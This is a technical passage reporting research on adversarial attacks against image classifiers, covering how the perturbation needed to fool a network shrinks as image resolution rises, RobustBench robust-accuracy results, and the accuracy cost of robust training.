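The experiment attacked 192 trained networks, covering every combination of four network designs, four resolutions, three data sets and four conditions: ordinary training, adversarial training and two methods of cleaning up the input. For each network, it measured the mean squared change at which attacks succeeded on 90% of the images the network had classified correctly.

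That change generally fell as resolution rose. Between 64 and 400 pixels, it fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 23 on ResynthDB for the most robust network at each resolution. The table gives these results as the typical change per channel (the square root of the mean squared change) and the 2-norm of the whole change.

| Data set | Typical change at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels | 2-norm at 64 pixels | At 400 pixels |
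|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2/255 | 0.45/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Attacks needed a smaller change per pixel but a larger 2-norm. The mean squared change would have fallen by a factor of 39 if the 2-norm had stayed constant, as the limit for uniform images does, and would not have fallen at all if the photographs had behaved like the enlarged digits. The results lie between these two cases.

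The limit for uniformly random images does not apply to photographs. In any class that fills at most half of the continuous cube, fewer than 10% of uniformly random members survive a 2-norm change of 0.66. On the two sets of photographs, the attacks needed 3 to 8 times that distance to succeed on 90% of images.

The increasing fragility at larger image sizes is probably avoidable. A classifier could average each 4-by-4 block of a 256-pixel image and pass the result to the 64-pixel network. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker would need about as large a change per pixel as at 64 pixels. For Food-30, that is almost four times the mean squared change that defeated the best 256-pixel network. Accuracy on unaltered pictures would fall somewhat, because the networks for smaller images were typically less accurate.

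One of the four designs resizes every image to 224 pixels before classifying it. With ordinary training on Food-30, the mean squared change it withstood still fell by nearly half as image size rose from 256 to 400 pixels, so at least part of the effect does not require a larger network input. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of images or the networks.

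They also tested attacks that had to produce a particular wrong label. Averaged across target labels, these needed 2 to 4 times the mean squared change of attacks that could produce any wrong label. A theorem in the same paper implies that this extra change becomes negligible in high dimensions, but it assumes a bounded density and a minimum share of the cube for every class. The second assumption is doubtful too, since some ImageNet networks gave a million noise images the same label.

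### Robust accuracy on photographs

The best robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10 is 73.71% at 8/255, compared with 44.04% for the leaderboard's 2018 entry. On CIFAR-100, a similar data set with 100 categories, the leaderboard's best is 42.66%.

RobustBench runs a standard set of attacks called AutoAttack, accepts stronger ones from other researchers, and reports the lowest accuracy any of them has produced. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of the top result is about 0.4 percentage points, so the possibility of a stronger, undiscovered attack is a greater source of uncertainty.

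The top network misclassifies 6.3% of unaltered images and 26.3% under attack. The error region that Mahloujifar and colleagues found in 2019 grew from 5.9% to 18.1% at the same perturbation size. The gap between trained networks and that region is now much smaller than in 2019, though a better search might find a region that grows less.

Robust accuracy, unlike the uniform robust fraction, depends only on the test photographs and the images close to them. The 8-bit images that an attacker could reach from the 10,000 test photographs make up less than 10^(−3,600) of the image space. Changing the labels of all these images could reduce robust accuracy to zero without measurably changing the robust fraction of any class large enough to sample.

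Robust training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared robust networks with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On these images, the robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate for CIFAR-10, 17.5 for CIFAR-100 and 8.5 for ImageNet.

A score of 100% may not be a sensible goal. Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained the top CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images, fitted formulas that predict robust accuracy from network size and the amount and quality of training data. The predictions level off near 90%. In a small study, people also scored about 90% on images altered to fool the network, because roughly a tenth of those images no longer fitted their original labels. One altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it, but the benchmark still accepts only "horse" as correct.
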